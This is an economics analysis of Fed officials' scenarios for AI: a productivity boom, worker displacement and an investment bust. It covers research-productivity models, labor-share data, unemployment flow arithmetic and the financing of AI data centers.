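growth from new ideas = number of researchers × research productivity,

where research productivity is the growth that each researcher contributes. The number of researchers had risen enormously over the decades while growth had not, so research productivity must have fallen. For the US economy as a whole, they found that it halved about every 13 years. In computer chips, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of components every two years.

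If AI doubled every researcher's output once, it would make up for about 13 years of that decline. Growth would jump, then drift back toward its old rate as discoveries became harder again. In Jones's models, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of combined human and machine research effort. Keeping growth steady when research productivity halves every 13 years requires effort to rise by about 5.5 percent a year. On the simplifying assumption that all productivity growth comes from ideas, raising it from 2 to 3 percent for good would require effort to rise by a little over 8 percent a year.

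If AI could do everything a researcher does, research effort would grow far faster than 8 percent. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient each year. Money and Banking mentions theoretical models, discussed by Trammell and Korinek, in which AI automates both research and production and growth accelerates to rates far beyond any in history.

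The best reason for doubt is that research has bottlenecks. Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what a technology does well than on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. For example, a project might need 60 days of reading, coding and analysis, then 40 days of laboratory experiments. If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI does the desk work instantly, the project still takes 40 days. To keep growth high, AI would have to go on taking over new kinds of tasks, including the experiments.

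Carollo and colleagues report that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Their examples are OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluid motion, AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, and the coding tools that help researchers build AI. In mathematics and software, a computer can do the work from beginning to end. A protein's shape may help a chemist find a drug, but the drug still needs years of trials. These examples of faster innovation in some fields fall well short of the broad change that Warsh's argument needs.

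### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about AI between October 2025 and February 2026. According to Money and Banking, they described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked how each would affect the economy. They counted an ability only if a machine could do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person.

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Median forecast of annual productivity growth by 2050 |
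|---|---|---|
| Slow | Serves as an assistant | 2% |
| Moderate | Serves as a collaborator; drives a car as well as a person | 3% |
| Rapid | Compresses years of research into days; outperforms administrative staff; works in any home or factory | 4% |

On average the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance.

The forecast for rapid progress is surprisingly modest. AI that can do years of research in days, and physical work in any factory, would remove many of the bottlenecks that worry Jones. Yet the median economist expected growth to be only 2 percentage points higher than with AI that merely assists. Respondents also disagreed most about this case, with GDP forecasts about a third more spread out, and some expected growth above 10 percent a year in 2050.

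The 14 percent chance of rapid progress may already be too low. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, and Warsh said in August that progress had been faster than even its evangelists predicted a couple of years earlier. But a higher figure would change the average forecast very little. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28 percent and the chance of moderate progress fell by 14 points, expected productivity growth in 2050 would rise by 0.14 percentage points. This calculation treats the median forecast for each scenario as its expected value.

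On jobs, the economists were close to Warsh's optimistic scenario. They expected unemployment to be about the same however capable AI became, and employment to differ little over five years. They expected most of the effect on workforce participation to come over decades. However, they expected labor's share of income to fall several percentage points further by 2030 under rapid progress than under slow progress. This combination of plentiful jobs and a shrinking share of income for workers doesn't fit neatly into either of Warsh's two booms.

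A separate panel's views are closer to the dynamo view. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed several hundred experts every month since mid-2025. They most often expect AI to eventually rank in importance with electricity and the automobile, and they see about a one-in-three chance that it will rank with the printing press.

### How much of the recent growth comes from AI?

US productivity growth has improved in recent years. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the latest official figures for the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked rose by 0.1 percent, so productivity accounted for nearly all the growth.

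Productivity estimates for a single quarter are unreliable. Statisticians first put growth in the second quarter at 1.4 percent, then revised it to 2.1. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. As a result, output per hour is almost 5 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

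AI probably explains little of this. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI has had a small effect on productivity in the whole economy and that the improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. According to Money and Banking, output per hour picked up after 2023 and AI-related investment surged after 2024, so the new equipment came too late to have caused the pickup.

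AI's contribution to spending is much larger and easy to mistake for a productivity gain. By early 2026, investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development was adding about 1 percentage point to GDP growth, just short of the 1999 peak. But GDP includes a data center as soon as a firm builds it, even if customers never find a profitable use for it. A productivity boom would have to show up among the firms that use AI. Jefferson made a similar distinction on 19 November. Schneider (2026) reports in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* that the vice chair said AI was already raising demand but any easing of prices from higher productivity would come later, and gave no date.

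Executives at the San Francisco conference described far larger gains than the national figures show. According to Brown, Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent. Erik Wexler, head of the health system Providence, said tools for transcribing appointments save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

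Both men may be right about their own organizations even though the national effect is small. Suppose software development takes up 2 percent of the country's working hours and every developer becomes five times as productive. The same software then needs only 0.4 percent, which saves the economy 1.6 percent of its hours. That would be a large one-time gain from a single occupation, but spread over five years it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

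Official statistics may also omit some of the early gains. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, its employees spend time learning to use it and reorganizing their work. Statisticians count those hours but not the know-how they produce, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the know-how helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

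This is a good reason not to treat weak figures as proof that AI has failed, but it could be used to excuse almost any disappointing number. A better test would be whether firms that adopted AI early have outperformed similar firms that waited. The Census Bureau surveys AI use every two weeks in a sample of 1.2 million businesses, but Money and Banking notes that nobody can yet link a firm's use of AI to its output, prices and staff numbers.

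### Who is gaining so far?

Workers can benefit from a boom even if their share of output falls. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay grows roughly as fast as productivity when that share is constant, and more slowly when it declines. The share was 53 percent in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how average pay would change over ten years.

| Productivity growth | Labor's share after ten years | Rise in real hourly pay |
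|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 53% | 22% |
| 3% a year | 53% | 34% |
| 3% a year | 50% | 27% |
| 3% a year | 48% | 22% |

With faster growth, the average worker would be better off than without the boom unless labor's share of income fell to about 48 percent or lower. That figure is a rough limit for calling the gains shared, though an average can hide large losses for some people.

Recently, a larger share of income has gone to owners. Times of Oman reports that workers' share was 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, which the bureau has apparently since revised upward. A broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter.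 According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the year, less than half as much as productivity. Before adjusting for inflation, pay rose by about 4.5 percent, so higher prices offset most of the increase. Warsh noted in August that profits at S&P 500 companies had grown by more than 20 percent over the past year. None of this shows that AI is responsible, since labor's share of income was falling long before generative AI existed. But an AI boom that began now would have to reverse the recent pattern, or at least slow it, to match Warsh's description.

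Competition is one way the gains could be widely shared. In the Jackson Hole speech, Warsh asked whether the price of older models would fall to the cost of running them. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. If competition drives that price down, more of the benefit goes to the firms that use AI. If those firms also compete hard, they pass some of it on to customers through lower prices. Workers then gain even if their pay doesn't rise, because it buys more.

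Pay depends on another of Warsh's questions, whether tokens will be "complementary or competitive to labor". When an AI assistant helps a nurse treat more patients, each hour of the nurse's time becomes more valuable, and hospitals have a reason to hire more nurses or pay them better. When AI does the whole job, the employer no longer needs the worker. Warsh also described AI as "potentially a new factor of production", alongside labor and capital, in which case its owners would also receive a share of income.

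### Signs that the scenario is under way

Early evidence is more likely to come from the way people work than from unemployment, which the surveyed economists expected to be similar in all three cases. Money and Banking recommends watching the share of working hours in which people use AI. A St. Louis Fed study estimated that share at 1.3 to 5.4 percent in late 2024, and experts expect it to reach about 18 percent by 2030. If people are 30 percent more productive in those hours, the increase would add 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is most of the 1 point in the example at the start of this section. The measure leaves out work that AI does on its own, so the effect could be larger.

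AI's share of electricity use also differs sharply among the survey's three cases, and figures for it already exist, but a data center uses power whether or not its customers are making money. Prices and quantities sold are more informative when taken together. If an industry that uses a lot of AI sells more while its prices fall relative to those of other industries, AI is probably making production cheaper. If it sells more and its prices rise, stronger demand is the likelier explanation.

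In the national figures, productivity growth would need to stay near 3 percent for several years while total hours worked kept rising. The evidence would be especially convincing if that growth continued after investment in data centers leveled off, because a growing stock of equipment could no longer explain it. Real pay would have to rise at least nearly as fast as productivity.

Warsh's claim about ideas needs separate evidence. Bloom, Jones and their co-authors measured how much research it took to improve computer chips, crop yields and medical treatments. If AI is making ideas easier to find, the research needed for each improvement should stop rising and begin to fall, both in fields that depend on experiments and in those where a computer can do all the work.

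## Faster growth with displaced workers

In Warsh's second scenario, growth is as strong as in the first, but friction in the labor market keeps displaced workers from finding new jobs quickly, and unemployment rises above its full-employment level. Friction means anything that slows the move to a new job, such as retraining, a license requirement or a house that is hard to sell.

Warsh gave this outcome less weight in the summer. According to FedScoop, he told a congressional hearing in July that there would be "more labor" and "more wages" if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies, though he added that this shock was probably bigger. By October he was saying that AI would create wealth but that the path might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

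### How a technology removes and creates work

Economists who study automation usually look at tasks instead of whole jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out this approach in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over a task, demand for the workers who did it falls. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more labor for the remaining tasks. Over time, firms also invent new tasks that people do better than machines.

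Suppose a law firm's paralegals spend ten hours on each case, five of them searching documents, and AI takes over the searching. If the firm handles the same number of cases, it needs half as many paralegal hours. If it lowers its prices and attracts 60 percent more cases, it needs 80 percent of the original hours. It will need more paralegals than before only if its caseload more than doubles. Clients who pay less for legal work also have more to spend on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, but few for paralegals.

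Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the size of these effects in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Yet unemployment was lower in 2017 than in 1987. Weak demand for labor can hold down pay and workers' share of income without leaving more people unemployed.

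The best argument that AI will create jobs is that many people already work in occupations that are fairly new. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. That is reassuring about the long run, but those occupations emerged over 78 years.

AI could also differ from earlier machines and software, which mostly took over routine tasks whose rules somebody could write down. Barr (2026) explained in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that AI learns from examples, so it can do complex work that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. If AI can also learn new tasks about as fast as firms invent them, new tasks will do much less to offset the losses.

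### From lost jobs to unemployment

The unemployment rate depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find them. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. The unemployment rate, u, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, which gives u = s ÷ (s + f).

If 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs and 33 percent of the unemployed find work each month, unemployment settles near 4.3 percent. That was the US rate in April 2026. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026), Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose academic research was on innovation, described it as in line with estimates of the lowest sustainable rate.

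If AI raises monthly job losses to 2 percent and lowers the job-finding rate to 30 percent, unemployment settles near 6.3 percent. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, about 3.2 million more people would be out of work. Most of the rise comes from the extra job losses, which alone would take unemployment to 5.7 percent. Slower job-finding alone would take it to 4.8 percent. About nine-tenths of the adjustment happens within six months.

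Very different labor markets can have the same unemployment rate. In February Barr said that employers were creating almost no jobs but also laying off few people, and called this a "delicate balance". If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 22 percent of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate is again about 4.3 percent. But if monthly job losses rise by half a percentage point, the rate rises to 6.4 percent, compared with 5.7 percent in the economy with more hiring.

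AI may partly explain the slow hiring. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that businesses were in an "interrogation phase" and would think about hiring once they knew what AI could do for them (Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026)).

How fast AI displaces workers matters as much as how many it displaces. In the table's hypothetical scenarios, six million people lose their jobs to AI, spread evenly over one year or three, and a constant share of those out of work find jobs each month.

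| Period of job losses | Average search for a new job | Displaced workers unemployed at the end of the period | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3 months | 0.5 million | 0.3 points |
| One year | 3 months | 1.5 million | 0.9 points |
| Three years | 12 months | 1.9 million | 1.1 points |
| One year | 12 months | 3.9 million | 2.3 points |

The same six million lost jobs can therefore be barely noticeable in the national figures or as bad as a recession. In every case, unemployment falls again after the layoffs stop. It would stay higher only if layoffs continued at the higher rate or workers continued to have more trouble finding jobs.

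A new job may also pay much less. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies in the early 1980s. Years later, the workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

The unemployment rate also doesn't count people who have given up looking for work. If 94 people are working and 6 are looking for work, the rate is 6 percent. If 2 of the 6 stop looking, it falls to about 4.1 percent, although nobody has found a job.

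### Barr's three scenarios

Governor Barr defined his February scenarios by how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it.

In the first scenario, AI spreads gradually, perhaps a little faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. Productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s. Some occupations shrink, others appear, and many existing jobs begin to involve AI. Unemployment may rise somewhat for a time because workers' skills don't match the available jobs, but many workers retrain, and real wages rise.

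The second scenario is the "jobless boom", in which AI's capabilities grow exponentially and firms adopt it extremely quickly. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, replace people in professional and service jobs, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. New companies built around AI drive out those that can't adapt. People still work in a few manual and highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers want to deal with a person. Layoffs cause widespread unemployment at first. Later many people leave the labor force, and Barr describes a large share of the population as "essentially unemployable". He says that society would have to rethink the safety net so that the gains did not go only to owners of capital and a few "AI superstars".

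In the third scenario, AI progress stalls because developers run out of training data, electricity or money, or firms lose interest when they see no quick improvement in productivity. AI might still become as common as email, but any boost to productivity is modest and fades. The main danger then moves from the labor market to the financial system.

| | Barr, February | Warsh, November |
|---|---|---|
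| What separates the scenarios | Speed of AI progress and adoption | Effects on growth, jobs and share prices |
| Favorable case | Gradual adoption, with some short-run unemployment | Shared gains, close to full employment |
| Job-loss case | Widespread unemployment, then a shrinking labor force | Unemployment above the full-employment level |
| Disappointing case | Progress or investment stalls; small productivity gains | Share prices fall; slowdown, then recovery without the productivity gains |

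Warsh's and Barr's lists of scenarios are similar, but their job-loss cases differ enormously in scale. An unemployment rate of 5.5 percent for a few years would fit Warsh's description but not Barr's jobless boom. Barr's central expectation is that disruption would be painful but "relatively short term". That outcome falls somewhere between his first two scenarios and is closer to Warsh's second scenario than the jobless boom is.

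Barr also weighed his scenarios against the evidence, which Warsh did not do in November. In February he thought the research so far best fitted gradual adoption, though it did not rule out something more extreme. He still held that position in September, when he said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare (Campbell (2026), in *Barr*).

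On 12 November, four days before Warsh's speech, Barr told an audience at Yale that the country should be ready for "serious short-term disruptions" to the job market, a phrase he had used in February. The Yale speech put more emphasis on competition among AI companies. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said competition could make AI a "cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that small businesses use to grow and hire. If a handful of companies dominate instead, more of the gains will go to their owners, and workers' share of income will keep falling. He saw "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

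Market power affects who receives the gains from AI more directly than it affects unemployment. A monopolist that charges a high price for AI makes replacing workers more expensive, so concentration could slow displacement. Barr's argument about jobs concerns small businesses, which can't use AI to expand if it is too expensive for them.

### Would lower interest rates help?

In an ordinary recession, the Fed can reduce unemployment by cutting interest rates. Cook has argued since February that this may not work if AI causes the unemployment. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) on 24 February, she said that in a productivity boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". Slack here means idle workers whom firms would hire if demand were stronger, so without it, lower rates might mostly add to inflation. Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees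 possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) quotes her saying that education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem.

Suppose AI replaces 100,000 insurance analysts while hospitals are short of 100,000 nurses. If the Fed cuts rates, people spend more, including on health care. Hospitals then want even more nurses and raise their pay to attract them. The analysts are still unemployed, because most of them would need at least a few years to become nurses. In the flow formula, lower rates can raise f only if employers have use for the people who are looking for work.

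Warsh and Cook may therefore be describing different problems. Warsh puts unemployment above the full-employment level. If unemployment reached 5.5 percent and that level were still 4.3 percent, the Fed could in principle lower unemployment by 1.2 points without pushing up inflation. But in September Cook reiterated that AI could cause "at least a temporary increase in the unemployment rate" and possibly raise the underlying level, according to Saphir and Schneider. If the full-employment level had also risen to 5.5 percent, there would be no slack to remove.

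Cook's argument is sound for workers like the analysts, but it probably does not apply to everyone who would lose a job. People without a paycheck spend less, so restaurants and shops near the insurers lose business and lay off staff. Lower rates can help those workers, because their old jobs would return if customers did. Some of the analysts would also take jobs that need little retraining, and the added competition for those jobs would hold down wages and prices.

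Central bankers have mistaken one kind of unemployment for the other before. In August 2010, with the unemployment rate at 9.5 percent, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that most unemployment came from a mismatch between workers and jobs, which the Fed could do little about. He had changed his mind by 2012, and unemployment later fell to 3.5 percent while inflation mostly stayed below 2 percent. Policymakers made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when they aimed for lower unemployment than the economy could sustain. Barr, who shares Cook's view that monetary policy can't fix structural changes, concedes that officials may struggle to recognize them as they happen.

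### A "China shock" for office workers?

Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reported from the San Francisco conference that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock". The term comes from research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on how the surge in imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s affected American workers.

*The China Syndrome* (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and compared those whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods with those whose industries did not. Because American demand also affects imports, the paper used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's own rise. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese competition. A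 later study by the same economists, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, estimated the total loss from 1999 to 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Economists were more surprised by how long the losses lasted than by their total. Many had expected displaced workers to move to other industries or towns within a few years. The growth in import competition leveled off around 2010, but in 2019 the hardest-hit places still had lower employment rates and incomes. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors followed individual workers in a 2025 study and found that the number of jobs in these places had eventually recovered, mainly because young people entered service industries. They also found that few of the former factory workers had moved away.

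By late 2006, manufacturing had lost about 3 million jobs since 2000, yet the national unemployment rate was only 4.4 percent. An AI shock to a few occupations or cities could be just as hard to see in the national rate.

The comparison is weaker on geography. Furniture and textile towns often depended on one industry, so a factory closure also hurt local shops and house prices. Office workers are more likely to live in large cities with many kinds of employer. Nick Bloom, who spoke on a panel at the San Francisco conference, and several co-authors found that after the China shock, places with well-educated workforces, including much of the West Coast and many large cities, replaced a substantial part of their lost manufacturing work with service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South did not. Towns that rely on call centers or back offices may have more in common with those parts of the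 Midwest and South.

Education and income also helped individuals. In 2014 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song reported that high earners in exposed industries tended to move to other employers with little loss of pay, while low earners lost much more. An AI shock should hurt less if white-collar workers are equally mobile. They may not be, because the high earners of the 2000s could escape by leaving manufacturing, whereas an accountant who loses a job to AI may find that banks, insurers and consulting firms all use the same software.

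Imports from China moved production abroad, while AI can raise output at home, and the extra income can pay for new services and for help to those who lose out. But China's entry into world markets was largely a one-time change, while AI keeps improving, so a worker who retrains may have to do it again.

The China shock is more useful as a warning about how slowly people adjust than as a forecast of how many will lose their jobs. Manufacturing employed about 17 million Americans in 2000. Office and professional occupations employ several times as many, so losing even a small percentage of those jobs would affect a large number of people.

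### Evidence so far

The most discussed evidence of displacement concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do. After generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work, and pay changed little.

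The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for technology companies as a whole can't explain the result, though something that affected only junior programmers could. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Firms that were cutting back anyway might have started with their least experienced staff.

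Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied the question from the employers' side, using résumés and job postings covering about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 8 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment did not fall. Adopters mostly slowed their hiring and did not lay off more people. But adopters differ from other firms in many ways and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

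These findings can be right even though they seem to conflict with studies in which AI assistants help inexperienced workers most, which can also be right. Barr cites such studies as a reason to expect smaller pay gaps. If an assistant lets a new customer service agent handle a third more calls, each new agent is worth more, but a company with a fixed number of calls needs a quarter fewer such agents.

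The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect on workers comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found essentially no effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers who used AI saved about 3 percent of their time. The records are excellent, but they end in 2024, when AI tools were far weaker than in late 2026. A survey of people who already have jobs is also a poor way to detect whether employers are hiring fewer beginners.

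Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the US mix of occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Menaka Hampole and colleagues used data on tasks and firms from 2010 to 2023, which mostly covers older kinds of AI. They found that demand fell for the occupations most exposed, but the firms became more productive and hired more people overall, so the net effect on employment was small. They also found that workers did better when AI could do only some of their tasks, because they could put more effort into the rest. That protection will weaken as AI becomes able to do more of each job.

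Beginners could suffer real harm without much change in the national figures. Suppose 3 million people aged 22 to 25 work in the exposed occupations. A loss of 13 percent would be 390,000 jobs, and if everyone who lost one were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. A bad start can also lower workers' earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first and took around ten years to catch up.

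The job losses employers expect would also be hard to see in the unemployment rate. Axios cites surveys in which firms predict that AI will reduce their employment by almost 1 percent over three years. Across the US economy, that would be about 1.6 million jobs, or 44,000 a month. If displaced workers took three months to find other work, these losses would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. But firms may be poor judges of a technology that is changing this quickly. Cook said in May that many businesses she hears from expect AI to change their practices fundamentally, although most small firms in a Fed survey reported no effect on their labor costs so far.

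AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the evidence does not show that the displacement scenario has begun. Most of the data predate the models of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects those models will have.

### Data that would reveal displacement

This scenario would require high unemployment and high productivity growth at the same time. If unemployment rose to 5.5 or 6 percent while productivity grew at close to 3 percent a year, displacement would be a serious possibility but not certain, because firms also cut staff faster than output in some recessions. The combination would need to last a year or two, with GDP growing strongly throughout.

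Slow job growth is a much weaker sign. In February Barr noted that the labor force had hardly grown over the previous year either, and an economy with few new workers needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

The job-finding rate would help show whether displaced workers were struggling to find new jobs. Researchers can compare the share of unemployed people from exposed occupations who find work each month with the share from other occupations. If the share fell from 33 to 25 percent for exposed occupations but held steady for the others, a general lack of demand would be an unlikely cause. The official household survey covers only about 60,000 households a month, so its figures for a single occupation are noisy. Payroll records like ADP's would probably show a change sooner.

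Weekly figures on new claims for unemployment benefits could miss a halt in hiring beginners, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Cook described claims as low and stable in May. A rise in claims from experienced office workers would be more informative, because these workers have been largely unaffected so far.

Job vacancies can help answer Cook's question of whether lower interest rates would help. If unemployment rises while employers in health care and construction still can't fill their openings, the unemployed probably lack the skills for the available jobs. If vacancies in those industries also fall, weak demand is the more likely explanation.

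The unemployment rate would not show all of the damage. It excludes people who have stopped looking for work, though their absence would show up as a fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. Pay in new jobs also matters, since a former analyst who drives a delivery van counts as employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks displaced workers about their new jobs and pay, but only every two years.

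## Disappointing returns, falling share prices and a slowdown

Warsh's third scenario starts from the present, in which companies have invested heavily in AI and their share prices have risen a long way. Then "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", in the words Rugaber quotes. The economy would slow, unemployment would rise, and the eventual recovery would come without the productivity gains that investors had paid for.

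Investors can lose money on a technology that works well. Dozens of American railroads went bankrupt in the 1870s and 1890s, yet freight kept getting cheaper. If AI companies compete until their prices barely cover their costs, shareholders will be disappointed, but customers will gain and productivity will still rise. Warsh's scenario would require AI to disappoint its customers as well.

### How much companies are investing, and with whose money

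US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them is roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, notes that this already exceeds spending during the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

Much of the money comes from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that their capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their operating cash flow for the first time. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. The Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that Amazon also builds warehouses,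 and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

Tom Barkin, the Richmond Fed president, has raised the concern that the investment may not pay off. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, the equipment lasts five years, and the buildings and power supply last twenty, the campus has to earn about $1.8 billion a year after running costs. If better chips make the equipment worthless after three years, the campus has to earn $2.5 billion a year, so rapid progress in AI hardware can hurt the people who paid for the previous generation.

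Companies increasingly borrow to cover the cost. The Fed examined this debt in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November, a twice-yearly review of weaknesses in the financial system. According to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of the bonds issued by nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

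The Bank of England's estimate is much smaller because it covers only bonds from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. The estimate is more than $305 billion for 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Besides issuing bonds, which appear on its balance sheet as debt, a technology company can promise to rent a data center that someone else will build, or guarantee the builder's loan. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have about $3 trillion in AI commitments that their balance sheets don't show as debt. Their balance sheets do show just over $800 billion in debt, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

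The two kinds of obligation total about $3.8 trillion. The Bank of England, which also counted both, estimated slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Neither total is a forecast of losses, since a company that has to pay rent on a data center also gets to use it.

### From a lower forecast to fewer jobs

Share prices can fall a long way after a small change in expectations. In the simplest formula for valuing a share,

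price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth).

If investors require a return of 8 percent a year and expect dividends to grow by 5 percent forever, a share is worth about 33 times its dividend. If they lower the growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth 25 times, a drop of a quarter, even if companies have not yet lost any customers. The share loses the same amount if expected growth stays at 5 percent and the required return rises to 9 percent, so higher interest rates could also set off the slump. The AI boom may be adding to that danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for capital to build data centers is pushing up real interest rates around the world.

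Companies that expect lower returns invest less. Even if investment only stops growing, the economy loses a source of growth. If data center spending starts at 2.5 percent of GDP and rises by 40 percent in a year, it adds about 1 percentage point to growth, before subtracting imports. If spending stays at the new level the following year, it adds nothing to growth. If it instead falls by 40 percent, it subtracts about 1.4 points.

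Shareholders also spend less when share prices fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, says people who credit AI with keeping the United States out of recession could mean one of two things, the wealth effect or investment. The richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of shares, so the first cuts would probably be to things like travel, restaurants and home improvements.

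Lenders are hit next, but they lose money only once the fall in prices exceeds the borrower's own stake. Suppose a developer borrows 80 percent of the cost of the $8.2 billion campus, or about $6.6 billion. If the tenant leaves and the campus loses 10 percent of its value, the developer bears the whole loss. If it loses 40 percent, it is worth $4.9 billion, and the lenders lose a quarter of what they lent. They then become more cautious with other borrowers, including firms outside the AI industry.

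### Who would bear the losses?

In many deals, a large technology company has promised to cover some of the lender's losses. Chip designers often guarantee their chips' future value so that AI companies can borrow against them. Chip designers and hyperscalers also buy stakes in the firms that use the chips. According to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, the Fed thinks this "circular financing" could limit the damage in a downturn because rich companies would absorb the losses. But those companies could lose far more than their balance sheets show, and their shares make up a large part of the stock market.

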